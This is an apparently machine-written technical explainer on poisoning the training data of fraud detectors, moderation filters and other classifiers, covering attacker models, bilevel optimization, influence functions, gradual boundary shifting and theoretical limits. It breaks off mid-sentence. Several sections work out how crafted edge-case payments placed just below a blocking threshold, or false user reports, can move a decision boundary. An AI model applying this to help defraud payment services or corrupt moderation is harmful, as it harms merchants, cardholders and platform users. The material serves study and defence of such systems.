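# Poisoning a classifier's training data with crafted edge cases: fraud detection, content moderation and recommender systems

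## Classifiers that keep learning from what outsiders submit

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through the examples it learns from. It matters most for models that keep learning after release from data that strangers supply. A payment company's fraud detector learns from past payments, a social platform's moderation filter from past posts, and a recommender system, which picks the products or videos to show each user, from past clicks and ratings. Anyone who can pay, post or click can therefore add to the training data, and some of those people gain if the model gets worse. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, traces the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a program that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008.

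Fraud detectors and moderation filters are classifiers, models that assign an input to a class, here usually "allowed" or "blocked". Each training example has a label, its recorded class, which may be wrong. Retraining means fitting the model again with data gathered since the last fit. In *Curie*, Laishram and Phoha (2016) distinguish two ways of keeping a model current. In an incremental update, the model changes a little with each new example. In periodic retraining, the owner collects examples in a buffer and trains a new classifier on them once a set time has passed or performance has dropped too far.

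An owner could keep out poisoned data by never retraining the model, but its performance would decline. In *SHERLOCK*, Lu, Hu and colleagues (2026) spent 90 days tracking a system that drafts fraud investigations at the Chinese retailer JD.com. Fraudsters' changing tactics reduced its performance twice, and updates restored it both times.

### From submission to label

Stripe's fraud detector, Radar, assesses more than 1,000 characteristics of an online payment and decides in under 100 milliseconds, according to *How we built it*, written in 2023 by an engineer at the payment company. Radar gives the payment a risk score from 0 to 99, according to Stripe's current documentation, *Transaction risk prevention*. By default, 65 marks elevated risk and 75 marks high risk, and Radar blocks high-risk payments unless the merchant chooses otherwise.

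In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) states the general rule with two thresholds, λ_L and λ_H. The system approves a payment if its score S is at most λ_L, blocks it if S is at least λ_H, and otherwise sends it to a human analyst.

The label arrives much later than the decision. The owner of a stolen card first has to notice the payment. According to a diagram in Visa's *merchant dispute resolution best practices* (2019), the cardholder then disputes the payment with the bank, the bank passes the dispute to the merchant's card processor, and the processor forwards it to the merchant, who either pays or contests it with documents. A payment reversed this way is called a chargeback, and chargebacks are the fraud detector's main source of delayed labels. Visa's rules give cardholders up to 120 days to dispute a fraudulent payment, according to the *Chargeback Rules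 Knowledge Guide*, a summary by the vendor Chargebacks911.

Many cases move faster than that. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports that a working detection system blocked only 1% of compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls the wait between a decision and its true label the "blind period", and puts the time from first suspicion to confirmation at six months or longer in bad cases. Some signals come early. On a product page archived in March 2021, Stripe listed the card networks' own fraud reports among the data that help it spot fraudulent charges before anyone disputes them.

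Analysts supply labels sooner, but only for the payments they look at, and a limited staff can check only a few alerts (*On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues*, 2022). Fraud that raises no alert stays unlabeled until a customer complains, and some customers rarely read their statements. One remedy, described in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018), is to combine a classifier trained on investigators' recent feedback with another trained on the delayed labels, using a weight between 0 and 1 to set how much each contributes. Merchants also provide labels. Stripe asks them to refund and report payments they believe are fraudulent, and its models respond to those reports.

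A post on a social platform can get its label in a similar way. A filter might give the post a low score and let it appear. If another user reports it as harassment two days later and a moderator takes it down, the platform records the label "blocked". If the filter instead withholds the post, the author may appeal, and a moderator who agrees with the author records "allowed". If nobody reports or appeals, the platform may keep the filter's own decision as the label. Platforms differ in how far they trust each signal. A user report usually takes almost no effort, whereas a card dispute passes through a bank. Google has reported that spammers tried to exploit how easy reporting is by marking spam as legitimate mail in Gmail.

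The model's past decisions also reach the training data through the people who check them. At JD.com, experts accepted 82% of the system's analyses, and the reviewed cases supply examples for its later training. Reviewers who see the system's conclusion first may lean towards it and confirm an error, which can then enter the training data as a correct label.

### What a blocked payment never shows

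Labels are selective when a system's decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees. *SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) describes this for payments at the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. Fraud that the system missed shows up later among settled payments, but a blocked payment never settles, so it can never produce the clean record that would prove it was legitimate.

Stripe says that about 1 payment in 1,000 is fraudulent and that Radar wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. A million payments would then include roughly 1,000 frauds and nearly 1,000 legitimate payments that Radar blocked. Chargebacks can reveal frauds, but they don't reveal the legitimate payments that were blocked.

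Owners can recover part of the missing information. Stripe modifies the reported risk score for a small subset of payments to measure errors and gather training data. Deng proposes random audits, which give an unbiased sample but take time from the same analysts who handle the uncertain cases. Tan and colleagues use a model that grades payments from 1 to 5 and starts blocking at 4. They estimate the outcomes of the blocked 4s from the known outcomes of the 3s, which went through. The estimate is reliable only to the extent that the two groups are alike, and attackers have the most reason to place crafted payments just below the blocking threshold.

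Deng also proves that past data alone cannot determine how risky today's approvals are. Two scenarios can match on every score, audit and label observed so far, even though all the payments now being approved are honest in the first and fraudulent in the second. The owner sees the same data and makes the same decision in both, but the true error rate is 0 in the first and 1 in the second. Any guarantee therefore needs an added assumption about how fast conditions change. Deng's own guarantee requires the owner to fix an allowance for change in advance, which an adversary may exceed.

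The delay can also keep a model from learning about an attack in time. Tan and colleagues replayed nine weeks of Coinbase payments with a two-week lag before labels became available. In week 8, a single coordinated burst accounted for 206 of the 235 confirmed frauds. A conventional model that was retrained periodically missed much of the burst, and that week's labels would have become usable only after the replay ended.

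### Moving the point and moving the line

Each payment can be plotted as a dot on a sheet of paper. Dots are further right when the purchase is larger relative to the customer's usual spending, and higher up when the device has used more cards. Honest payments cluster at the lower left and frauds at the upper right. The classifier draws a line between them, called the decision boundary, allowing payments on one side and blocking those on the other. Real systems use far more than two measurements, so the boundary is a surface, but the same idea applies. A synthetic edge case is a payment that an attacker designs to fall close to the boundary, or in an area with few genuine payments to determine where the boundary goes.

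Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, use a similar picture to distinguish evasion from poisoning. In evasion, the attacker moves one dot across the existing line. In poisoning, the attacker adds dots to the training data so that the retrained classifier draws the line somewhere else. Poisoning can therefore change how the classifier labels inputs that the attacker does not control. Their example is a malware detector that learns to block a competitor's harmless app.

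Researchers distinguish several forms of poisoning:

- **Clean-label poisoning** uses examples whose labels a careful reviewer would accept as correct. An unusual purchase that someone makes with their own card is honest, and "allowed" is the right label, but the dot may still pull the line towards the frauds.
- **A backdoor** ties the error to a trigger. The attacker adds examples that share some chosen mark, such as an odd phrase, and the model learns to allow whatever carries the mark while it treats everything else normally. The attacker must control both some training data and the later input.
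- **A subpopulation attack** bends the line around one kind of input, say first purchases from a single region, and leaves overall accuracy almost unchanged. NIST notes that the number of poisoned examples it needs grows with the size of the group.

NIST defines the clean-label case slightly differently, as one where the attacker doesn't control the labels. In its example, outsiders submit files to a malware database and antivirus tools label them. A payment can meet NIST's definition but not the other one. If nobody disputes a purchase on a stolen card, it ends up with a false label, even though the attacker never altered the records.

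That undisputed purchase also links evasion to poisoning. Suppose a simple classifier rates suspicion from 0 to 100 and blocks any payment above a boundary midway between the averages of its allowed and blocked training examples. It has 100 allowed examples averaging 20 and 100 blocked examples averaging 80, so the boundary is 50. An attacker makes 25 fraudulent payments at 48, and all of them pass. At this point the attack is only evasion. If nobody disputes the payments, they enter the next training set as "allowed". The average of that class rises to 25.6 and the boundary to 52.8, so a payment at 52, which the old model would have blocked, now passes. The poisoning share, meaning poisoned examples as a fraction of all training examples, is 25 in 225, or about 11%.

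Chargebacks would reverse the effect. If all 25 payments are correctly labelled as fraud, the average of the blocked class falls to 73.6 and the boundary falls to 46.8. The retrained classifier then catches the fraud, but it also blocks any honest payment between 46.8 and 50. That result might suit an attacker who wanted honest customers turned away.

### What attackers can do, and what they want

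Anyone who can use the service can add inputs, but rarely without limit. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) lists the obstacles for a payment fraudster, who has a limited number of stolen or cloned cards and faces a detector that treats each card according to its history. Feedback is also slow, because a fraudster whose card still works today has little way of knowing whether an analyst will flag it tomorrow. The ability to influence labels is separate and varies more between services. Platform users can file reports directly, while a card thief mostly has to hope that nobody reviews the transactions.

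Knowledge of the model matters because an attacker has to predict how a new training example will shift the decision boundary. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows almost nothing beyond the model's outputs. Attackers with partial knowledge often build a surrogate model that imitates the target and test their examples on it.

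Suciu and colleagues found the usual grades too coarse and instead described an attacker on four dimensions: which features (measured properties of the input) the attacker knows, which learning algorithm, which training examples, and which features the attacker can change. The last dimension limits which examples an attacker can craft. A fraudster can choose the amount of a purchase, for example, but cannot give a new account ten years of history.

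An attacker may want the classifier to pass harmful inputs (false negatives) or block harmless ones (false positives). The attacker may also want to degrade the model for everyone until its owner stops using it. NIST considers such broad attacks usually detectable, because ordinary accuracy measures fall sharply, and narrow ones notoriously hard to defend against. Accuracy can't be measured until labels arrive, however, so a fraud team would notice even a broad attack late.

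### What each kind of evidence can establish

A mathematical proof about poisoning holds for every attack that meets its assumptions, including attacks nobody has tried. Its weakness is that a real service may be unable to check those assumptions, such as a cap on the number of poisoned examples.

Researchers can show that poisoned examples caused a model's errors by planting them in a known data set and comparing the model trained with and without them. They also decide how strong the attacker is, and Suciu and colleagues warn that generous assumptions about the attacker's abilities give a false picture of the threat. Laishram and Phoha assume that their attacker knows everything about the classifier, and they say that a real attacker is unlikely to.

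Simulations, such as those researchers have run on bank payment data, come closer to a working service because they can keep the order of events and the delay before labels arrive. But the customers and fraudsters in the recorded data do not react to the new model. In the replay by Tan and colleagues, a payment that their system would have blocked still appears in the customer's later history.

Only an incident report can show that attackers have tried something against a live system, and even that may not show that the model changed. NIST describes a commercial phishing-page detector that passed uncertain cases to analysts. Among 4,600 such cases, researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to fool the detector, mostly with simple tricks such as cropping and blurring. NIST classifies this as evasion. It could be called poisoning only if those pages also entered a later training set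 and moved the decision boundary, which only the detector's owner can check.

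## How added examples move a decision boundary

The owner's training procedure sets the decision boundary by searching for the model that best fits all the training examples, including any that an attacker has added. The attacker can therefore move the boundary only indirectly, and has to predict how the search will turn out. Researchers formulate this as one optimization problem nested inside another.

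### The attacker's problem and the owner's

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) describes how an attacker can choose a single training example to add. A support vector machine draws the boundary that leaves the widest margin between two classes. Its training loss, the hinge loss, counts only the examples that fall inside the margin or on the wrong side of it. The attacker fixes the new example's label and searches for the position that most increases the retrained classifier's loss on a separate set of genuine data. The search starts with a copy of an example from one class, given the other class's label. It shifts the copy slightly in the direction that raises the loss fastest, refits the classifier and repeats until the gains become negligible. Because the loss has several peaks, the search finds a good position but not always the best one.

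Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, describe poisoning in general as an optimization problem with two levels. At the lower level, the owner finds the model that minimizes training loss on whatever data arrive. At the upper level, the attacker chooses those data to minimize the sum of risk, which is how far the resulting model is from the one the attacker wants, and effort, which is how much the attacker has to change the data. The best attack depends on how effort is measured. For a simple linear regression, Mei and Zhu show that an attacker who counts the total size of the changes does best to change a single data point, while one who counts squared changes does best to spread the change over many.

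Logistic regression is simple enough to write both levels out. The model multiplies each measurement in an input x by a weight, adds up the products to get a score w·x, and turns the score into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·x))

Here p is the estimated probability that the input belongs in the class "blocked". The label y is 1 for "blocked" and 0 for "allowed". If the owner blocks everything with p above one half, the boundary runs through the inputs where w·x = 0. The loss on a data set D is

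L(D, w) = −Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

which is small when the model gives high probability to the recorded labels. Now let C be the clean data and P the poisoned examples. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, fix the number of poisoned examples and their labels, and let the attacker choose their features within the range of the clean data:

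maximize L(C, ŵ) over the features of P,

where ŵ minimizes L(C ∪ P, w) + λ‖w‖²

The last term, called regularization, penalizes large weights, and λ sets how strongly. The attacker measures success only on the clean data, but the owner trains on both the clean and the poisoned data and cannot tell them apart. The same problem describes a subpopulation attack if the data in the upper line contains only first purchases from one region, or a backdoor attack if it contains inputs that carry a trigger.

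Bilevel problems are hard in general, but regularization helps here by guaranteeing that the owner's problem has exactly one solution, the point where the slope of the training loss is zero. An equation can therefore replace the owner's problem. Mei and Zhu used this substitution to follow the attacker's gradient. Costa and colleagues rewrite the equation so that only products of two bounded unknowns remain difficult. General-purpose solvers can then compute both an attack and an upper bound on the damage, although proving that an attack is the best possible remains hard.

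This formulation lets the attacker choose combinations of measurements that no real customer could produce, so its optimum is an upper limit on the loss a real attacker could cause. It also uses loss as a stand-in for errors, although loss can rise without a similar rise in errors. On a spam data set, Costa and colleagues found that raising the poisoned examples from 5% to 20% of the clean training set increased the attacker's loss from about 908 to 998, while test accuracy barely changed after its initial drop.

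### The pull of one example

The slope of the training loss is a sum with one term for each example. As the score w·x rises, p rises at the rate p(1 − p). An allowed example costs −log(1 − p), so its cost rises at the rate p(1 − p)/(1 − p) = p. A blocked example costs −log p, which changes at the rate −(1 − p) = p − 1. Both rates equal p − y. Since the score depends on the weights through x, each example contributes

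(p − y)x

to the slope. The owner's solution is the set of weights where all these contributions and the regularization term cancel:

Σ (p − y)x + 2λw = 0

This works like a balance of forces. One more example upsets the balance, and the weights shift until it returns. How far they shift depends on how quickly the other contributions change in response, which the Hessian matrix records:

H = Σ p(1 − p) x xᵀ + 2λI

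For a small shift Δw, the old contributions change by HΔw. Setting HΔw + (p − y)x to zero gives

Δw ≈ −H⁻¹ (p − y)x

Statisticians have used this approximation, the influence function, since the 1970s to find the data points that most affect a fitted model. Koh and Liang (2017) applied it to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. Adding an example changes the score of any other input t by about −(p − y) tᵀH⁻¹x, so the formula also estimates which future inputs the example will affect.

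A small example shows how the Hessian limits the effect of one added payment. Suppose 16 past payments came from a new region, half of them fraudulent, and the model gives each a fraud probability of 0.5. The region has its own weight, currently 0, the other weights stay fixed, and λ is 0.5. The Hessian for this weight is 16 × 0.25 + 1 = 5. An attacker then makes one more payment from the region that is labelled "allowed". Its pull is 0.5, so the weight falls by about 0.5/5 = 0.1, and the estimated fraud probability for every later payment from the region falls from 50% to about 48%. With 16,000 past payments instead of 16, the Hessian would be 4,001 and the probability would fall by about 0.003 of a percentage point.

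The approximation becomes less accurate as the attack grows. For ten such payments, simple addition gives a fall of 1.0 in the weight and a probability of 27%. Solving the balance equation exactly gives a fall of 0.69 and a probability of 33%, because each payment lowers p and so reduces the effect of the others. Koh and Liang call the effect of larger changes to the data an open question.

The formula works well for single examples. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on handwritten digits, then retrained it with one image removed at a time. The actual changes in loss closely matched the predicted ones. According to *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020), the result requires a loss that is strictly convex in the weights (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point) and a positive definite Hessian. Neural networks generally meet neither condition. Koh and Liang still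 found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes in a small image network, but they checked only the 100 most influential images.

### Which examples pull hardest

The size of the factor p − y is the gap between the model's estimated probability and the label. A payment with an estimated fraud probability of 0.02 that enters the data as "allowed" contributes a factor of 0.02. A payment on the boundary contributes 0.5, or 25 times as much, whichever label it gets. A payment rated 0.98 but labelled "allowed" contributes 0.98. Ordinary purchases that the model already classifies correctly therefore barely move it. In a support vector machine, correctly classified examples beyond the margin have no effect because they add nothing to the hinge loss. Biggio and colleagues warn that their search stalls if the planted example moves into that region.

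Koh and Liang saw the same pattern when they altered training images to cause errors on other images. Altering ambiguous and mislabelled training images was effective. Their model was least confident about a training photograph that showed both a dog and a fish, and an invisible change to that photograph flipped the predictions for 16 of 30 test photographs.

The formula uses the recorded label, whether or not it is correct. An honest purchase and a fraud that nobody disputed pull equally hard if both have p = 0.5, the same features and the label "allowed". This is why clean-label poisoning can work. A correctly labelled example can even worsen the model's predictions on similar cases. Koh and Liang found a correctly labelled image of a 7 that made their model less sure that another 7 was a 7.

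Edge cases are the strongest examples an attacker can get into a real service's training data with the label they want. On the arithmetic alone, flagrantly mislabelled examples would work better, and because the pull also grows with x, an extreme input with the wrong label would work best. In the linear version of the attack by Biggio and colleagues, the planted point moved outwards until it reached the corner of the permitted area. But suppose a service blocks everything above p = 0.5 and records undisputed payments as "allowed". Every fraud the attacker gets into the data then has y = 0 and p below 0.5, so its factor is simply p, which is largest just under the threshold.

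This limit does not apply to attackers who can directly influence labels. If the filter gives a harmless post a 0.02 probability of belonging to the "blocked" class, but false user reports lead the platform to label it "blocked", the factor has a magnitude of 0.98. Such an attack would push the filter towards blocking harmless posts.

An example's influence depends on how isolated it is as well as how surprising it is. In directions where the training data vary little, the Hessian is small and its inverse large, so a few examples can determine the model's prediction. Koh and Liang demonstrated this without an attacker, using a model that predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital. Their data covered about 20,000 patients, including 24 children under ten, and they removed 20 children who had not returned. Three of the remaining four had returned, and the model then misclassified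 many children in the test data. Each of the four was 30 to 40 times as influential as the most influential of the other patients. An attacker can create the same condition by adding examples in an empty region.

### A worked example with two classifiers

How many examples an attack needs depends heavily on the type of classifier. Suppose risk scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 for 1,000 legitimate payments and a mean of 4 for 50 frauds. A nearest-mean classifier, like the one in the earlier example of 25 undisputed frauds, has its boundary midway between the two means, at 2. To move the boundary to 3 while the fraud mean stays at 4, an attacker has to raise the legitimate mean from 0 to 2.

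Suppose first that the attacker can get any payment labelled legitimate. Adding k payments with a score of 3 raises the average score of legitimate payments to 3k/(1,000 + k), which equals 2 when k = 2,000. But the original classifier would block a payment with a score of 3, so someone would have to overrule it 2,000 times, or at least until the boundary has moved past 3.

If each payment has to pass on its own, the most useful place for it is the current boundary. Assume that the owner keeps all data and refits the classifier after every payment. Let m be the legitimate average at some moment and N the number of payments labelled legitimate. The boundary is at (m + 4)/2, which is (4 − m)/2 above the average, so one more payment there raises m by about (4 − m)/(2N). The gap 4 − m therefore shrinks by a fraction 1/(2N) with each payment. Adding up these steps from N = 1,000 gives

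4 − m = 4 √(1,000/N)

To reduce the gap from 4 to 2, the attacker has to quadruple N, which takes 3,000 payments. The first thousand move the boundary to 2.59, the second to 2.85 and the third to 3. Genuine payments arriving in the meantime would pull the average back, so the attacker would need even more.

The poisoning share is 66% in the first case and 74% in the second. Few attackers could supply that much of a large service's data. On clean payments in the original proportions, moving the boundary from 2 to 3 cuts the number of legitimate payments wrongly blocked from about 23 to about 1 and raises the number of missed frauds from about 1 to about 8. Total errors fall from 24 to 9 while the attacker's success rate rises sevenfold, so an owner who checked only overall accuracy would see an improvement and might not object.

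Another classifier divides the scores into narrow cells and gives each cell the majority label of its training examples. The cell between 2.9 and 3.1 should contain an average of 0.90 legitimate payments and 2.42 frauds, so the classifier blocks payments there. Adding two payments labelled legitimate, a poisoning share of 0.2%, raises the average legitimate count to 2.90, so the expected majority becomes legitimate. Actual counts are whole numbers that vary between samples. Two added payments produce a legitimate majority in about half of random samples, and three do so in nearly three-quarters.

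Every training example affects the whole boundary of a nearest-mean classifier, so each one has little effect. The voting classifier decides each cell separately, so an attacker can flip one cell with few examples but gains nothing outside it. In this case the cell contains only about 5% of ordinary frauds, but an attacker who knows where it is can place all later frauds in it.

Many classifiers are partly local and partly global. A decision tree, which splits the inputs into boxes and gives each box its own answer, is mostly local. A logistic regression is mostly global, but a rare feature with its own weight behaves locally, as with the 16 payments from a new region. Using more measurements per payment also makes local attacks easier. Six measurements, each divided into ten intervals, produce a million cells, and 1,050 payments leave nearly all of them empty. A single planted example would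 win the vote in any empty cell.

### Gradual shifting

The 3,000-payment attack relies on repeated retraining. If the owner refitted the classifier only once, payments planted at the original boundary of 2 could never move the boundary to 3, however many there were, because the legitimate average would stay below 2. If the owner refits after every 1,000 planted payments, and the attacker moves to the new boundary each time, the boundary goes to 2.50, 2.75, 2.91 and then past 3, which takes about 3,830 payments over four rounds. If the owner waited out a 120-day dispute period before trusting each round of labels, the attack would take more than a year.

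Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analysed this kind of attack on a detector that uses no labels. The detector computes the average of past inputs, called the centroid, and flags any input further than a distance r from it. Each accepted input joins the training data and moves the centroid. The attacker knows the detection method and the training data, and wants the detector to accept a particular input that is currently too far from the centroid.

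Kloft and Laskov prove that the best move is to place each new point exactly at distance r from the current centroid, on the line towards the target. With n original points, the first addition moves the centroid by r/(n + 1), the next by r/(n + 2), and so on. After k additions the total is

r [1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + k)] ≤ r ln(1 + k/n)

so the number of points the attacker needs grows exponentially with the distance. Nelson and Joseph had reached the same conclusion in 2006. It depends on the detector keeping everything. If the detector holds a fixed number of points, n, and discards an average one for each new arrival, every addition moves the centroid by r/n, and the attacker advances at a constant speed.

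| Shift of the centroid, in multiples of r | Points needed if all data are kept (n = 1,000) | Points needed with a fixed window of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1,720 | 1,000 |
| 2 | about 6,390 | 2,000 |
| 3 | about 19,090 | 3,000 |

Discarding a random point gives the same speed on average, and Kloft and Laskov expect discarding the oldest to work no better. They also tried replacing the stored point closest to the new one, which preserves more of the variety in the data. In simulations the attacker still advanced at a constant speed, which was higher when the inputs had more measurements. The same reasoning applies to the nearest-mean classifier. With a fixed window of 1,000 legitimate payments, the gap shrinks by a constant fraction with each payment the attacker adds, and the attacker needs about 1,390 payments instead of 3,000.

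A larger window slows the attacker but also slows the model's response to genuine changes in behaviour. Kloft and Laskov tested the attack on recorded web traffic with a window of 250 requests and 20 types of intrusion. The number of points the attacker had to replace before the detector accepted the intrusion was at most 35% of the window size. In that test the attacker controlled all the new data. When genuine traffic also arrives and the detector keeps accepting it, the attacker's share of the traffic limits the expected shift, however long the attack lasts.

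Models that update with each new example, without storing old ones, raise a further question of timing. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, studied linear classifiers that take a small step after every example:

new weights = old weights − η × (slope of the loss on the latest example, plus regularization)

The learning rate η sets the size of each step and usually shrinks over time. An altered example changes the weights immediately, which affects how the model responds to every later example, so its position in the stream matters. Wang and Chaudhuri distinguish attackers who care only about the final model from those who want errors throughout. In one of their strategies for the second goal, the attacker alters a run of early examples to teach the model the wrong pattern, then alters others at regular intervals to maintain it.

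Wang and Chaudhuri found that models whose learning rate falls quickly were more vulnerable. This seems to contradict Kloft and Laskov, who found that the falling weight of new data protected the model. The results probably differ because the attackers start at different times. Kloft and Laskov's attacker arrives after n clean points have fixed the centroid, whereas Wang and Chaudhuri's can alter any part of the stream, including the early examples that count most when the rate falls quickly. Wang and Chaudhuri's attacker also knows the entire stream in advance, which would be impossible in an attack on a live payment service.

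### Why requests for labels favour edge cases

Labels cost money, so some owners use active learning, in which the model helps select the inputs that people should label. A common rule is to select the inputs where the model is least certain, meaning those with p closest to 0.5. An example at p = 0.5 has a prediction error of 0.5 under either label, so it always has a substantial pull on the weights. It also adds the most to the Hessian, because p(1 − p) peaks there at 0.25, and so provides the most information about where the boundary belongs. For the same reasons, a planted example at the boundary has a large effect on the weights and then makes them harder for later examples to move.

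Labeling the examples closest to the boundary can also multiply an attacker's share of the training data. Suppose a service handles 100,000 payments a day and asks analysts to label the 200 closest to the boundary. If 50 of those 200 come from an attacker, the attacker supplies 0.05% of the day's traffic but 25% of its newly labeled examples. If the analysts labeled 200 payments at random instead, an average of 0.1 would come from the attacker.

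Human review protects against some of this. If the 50 payments are fraudulent and the analysts recognize them, the labels tighten the boundary, just as chargebacks do. The attacker gains only if the analysts make mistakes, if the attacker wanted more false positives, or if the attack is clean-label. Careful reviewers make a clean-label attack more reliable because they assign the label the attacker expects. Even a payment that the analysts label as fraud uses up a review that might have gone to a genuine case. How large these effects are in a working service depends on how it selects cases and how often its reviewers are right, and neither can be calculated from the influence formula.

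## What can be proved about the limits of poisoning

The influence formula estimates what one example does to one kind of model. Some limits apply to every model an owner could choose. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied a learner that draws random examples of two classes, where each example has a probability β of coming from an attacker. The attacker knows the true rule separating the classes, sees the learner's internal state and has unlimited computing power. Kearns and Li prove that no learner can guarantee an error below

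β / (1 − β)

on every distribution of data. If β is 1%, this floor is about 1.01%, and if β is 10%, it is about 11.1%. Neither more data nor more computing lowers it.

### Two situations with the same data

The proof constructs two situations that look identical to the learner. Suppose there are four kinds of payment, A, B, C and D. A is always fraudulent and D is always honest. B is fraudulent and C is honest in the first situation, and they swap roles in the second. In each situation, the fraudulent kind out of B and C makes up 1 in 99 genuine frauds, and the honest kind makes up 1 in 99 genuine honest payments.

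Suppose the learner collects 10,000 examples labelled "fraud", 100 of them from the attacker. In the first situation the genuine examples are, on average, 9,800 of A and 100 of B, and the attacker adds 100 of C. In the second they are 9,800 of A and 100 of C, and the attacker adds 100 of B. The learner sees the same examples both times. The attacker does the same to the examples labelled "honest". If the learner blocks B, it wrongly blocks 1 in 99 honest payments (1.01%) in the second situation, and if it allows B, it misses 1 in 99 frauds in the first.

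These limits depend on the attacker's freedom to choose examples. When labels flip at random instead, many learners can reach any desired accuracy as long as the flip rate stays below one half, according to *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025).

Kearns and Li also prove a guarantee in the owner's favour, assuming that the true rule is on a finite list of candidates and that the learner has enough examples. If β is below a quarter of the target error, a rule that contradicts only a small part of the sample will very probably meet the target. With 1% poison, an owner could therefore get the error down to just above 4%, although checking every candidate might take impossibly long. Getting close to the floor also takes a lot of data. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that, for a target error ε, the number of examples must grow at least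 in proportion to ε/Δ², where Δ is how far β lies below the highest share that ε permits, so halving Δ quadruples this lower bound.

Kearns and Li give a faster method, in which the owner trains many times, each time on a small fresh sample, and keeps the model whose predictions match the most labels in a larger sample. If each run uses 1,000 examples and 0.69% of the data are poisoned, about 1 run in 1,000 contains no poison, so a few thousand runs should include a clean one.

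Training on only one class is much riskier. For rules of the form "block if these features are present and those are absent", with 101 yes-or-no features, a learner trained only on confirmed frauds cannot guarantee a target error of 1% once 1 training example in 10,000 is malicious.

### How a small overall error hides a lost fraud pattern

Overall error is an average, in which each group of inputs counts according to its size:

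overall error = Σ (group's share of the data × error within the group)

Suppose 10,000 of a service's million payments are fraudulent, and 1,000 of those follow one pattern, such as gift-card purchases from new accounts. Missing all 1,000 would add only 0.1 percentage points to a model's overall error, about a tenth of the 1.01% floor. A model that never blocked any payments would have an overall error of 1%, also below the floor.

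Kearns and Li avoid part of this problem by measuring error separately in each class, so the lost pattern counts as 10% of all frauds. But the attacker's share also has to be measured by class. Ten thousand planted examples would make up about 1% of the "honest" class if labelled "honest", but half of the "fraud" class if labelled "fraud", and learning becomes impossible at one half.

By the same arithmetic, a guarantee on overall error can keep the pattern's error to 10% only if it limits overall error to 0.01%, because all the errors might fall inside the pattern. No learner can guarantee that once the poisoning share exceeds about 0.01%, or 100 examples in a million, which is a tenth of the pattern's 1,000 genuine examples. In the worst case, then, the attacker has to plant as many examples as there are in the group under attack, however large the rest of the data set is. In the proof,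 100 planted payments were enough to cancel out 100 genuine ones.

### Data that resist poisoning

Real data can be much easier to defend than the worst case. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran the strongest known attacks on several data sets. The attacker knew everything about the training process and added 3 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones. The owner trained a linear support vector machine without filtering the data.

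| Data set | Error before attack | Added error, in percentage points | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ size of permitted region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 6 or 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (census records, high or low income) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Photographs, dog or fish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron (emails, spam or not) | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

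The last two columns compare properties of the clean model's scores. Separation is the distance between the two classes' average scores, and spread is the standard deviation within a class. The permitted region contains every example the attacker is allowed to submit, and its size is the range of scores those examples can have. A dataset is harder to poison when the classes are far apart, scores vary little within each class, and the permitted region is small.

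A classifier's error before an attack is a poor predictor of how much poisoning can increase it. When Suya and colleagues removed the 3% of Enron emails closest to the decision boundary, the error without poisoning fell to 0.2%, but the attack still raised it by 33.1 percentage points.

They also prove an upper limit on the damage. Training picks the model with the lowest total loss, so the poisoned model's total loss cannot exceed what the clean model would have scored on the same data. This gives

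error after attack ≤ clean model's average loss + ratio of poisoned to clean examples × largest loss that a permitted example can cause the clean model

Suppose the average loss is 0.02 and the ratio is 3%. With the hinge loss, an example 10 units on the wrong side of the boundary has a loss of 11, so if the region extends that far, the limit is 0.02 + 0.03 × 11 = 35%. The limit is lower for a fraudster whose payments have to pass before they can be labelled "allowed". Such a payment can be on the boundary but not beyond it, so its loss is at most 1 and the limit is 5%. The 5% limit holds for only one retraining, because the boundary may have moved afterwards.

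Suya and colleagues work out the best attack exactly for one-dimensional data with two bell-shaped classes of equal spread. Their simplified classifier can only choose a threshold and which side of it to block. The best attack places all the poison at the two ends of the permitted region, with the wrong labels. If the region is large enough, the classifier reverses and blocks the wrong side. With class averages four standard deviations apart, its error would rise from 2.3% to 97.7%. If the region is too small, the threshold only shifts. Greater separation between the classes makes the reversal harder.

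This explanation has been worked out for linear models and for attacks on overall accuracy. The pattern across data sets is a correlation, and the two ratios do not predict how much error an attack will add. For Adult, they match the added error only when calculated on examples the clean model classified correctly. An experiment on pictures of trucks and ships suggests that owners can make their models harder to poison. Better feature extractors, which turn raw pixels into measurements, raised both ratios and reduced the damage. Fraud data may be less favourable, because fraudsters reduce the separation by trying to make their payments look ordinary.

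### Why some groups are easier to attack

An attacker who wants one kind of payment to pass has a particular model in mind. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, prove a minimum number of examples for reaching a chosen model. Leaving regularization aside, it is

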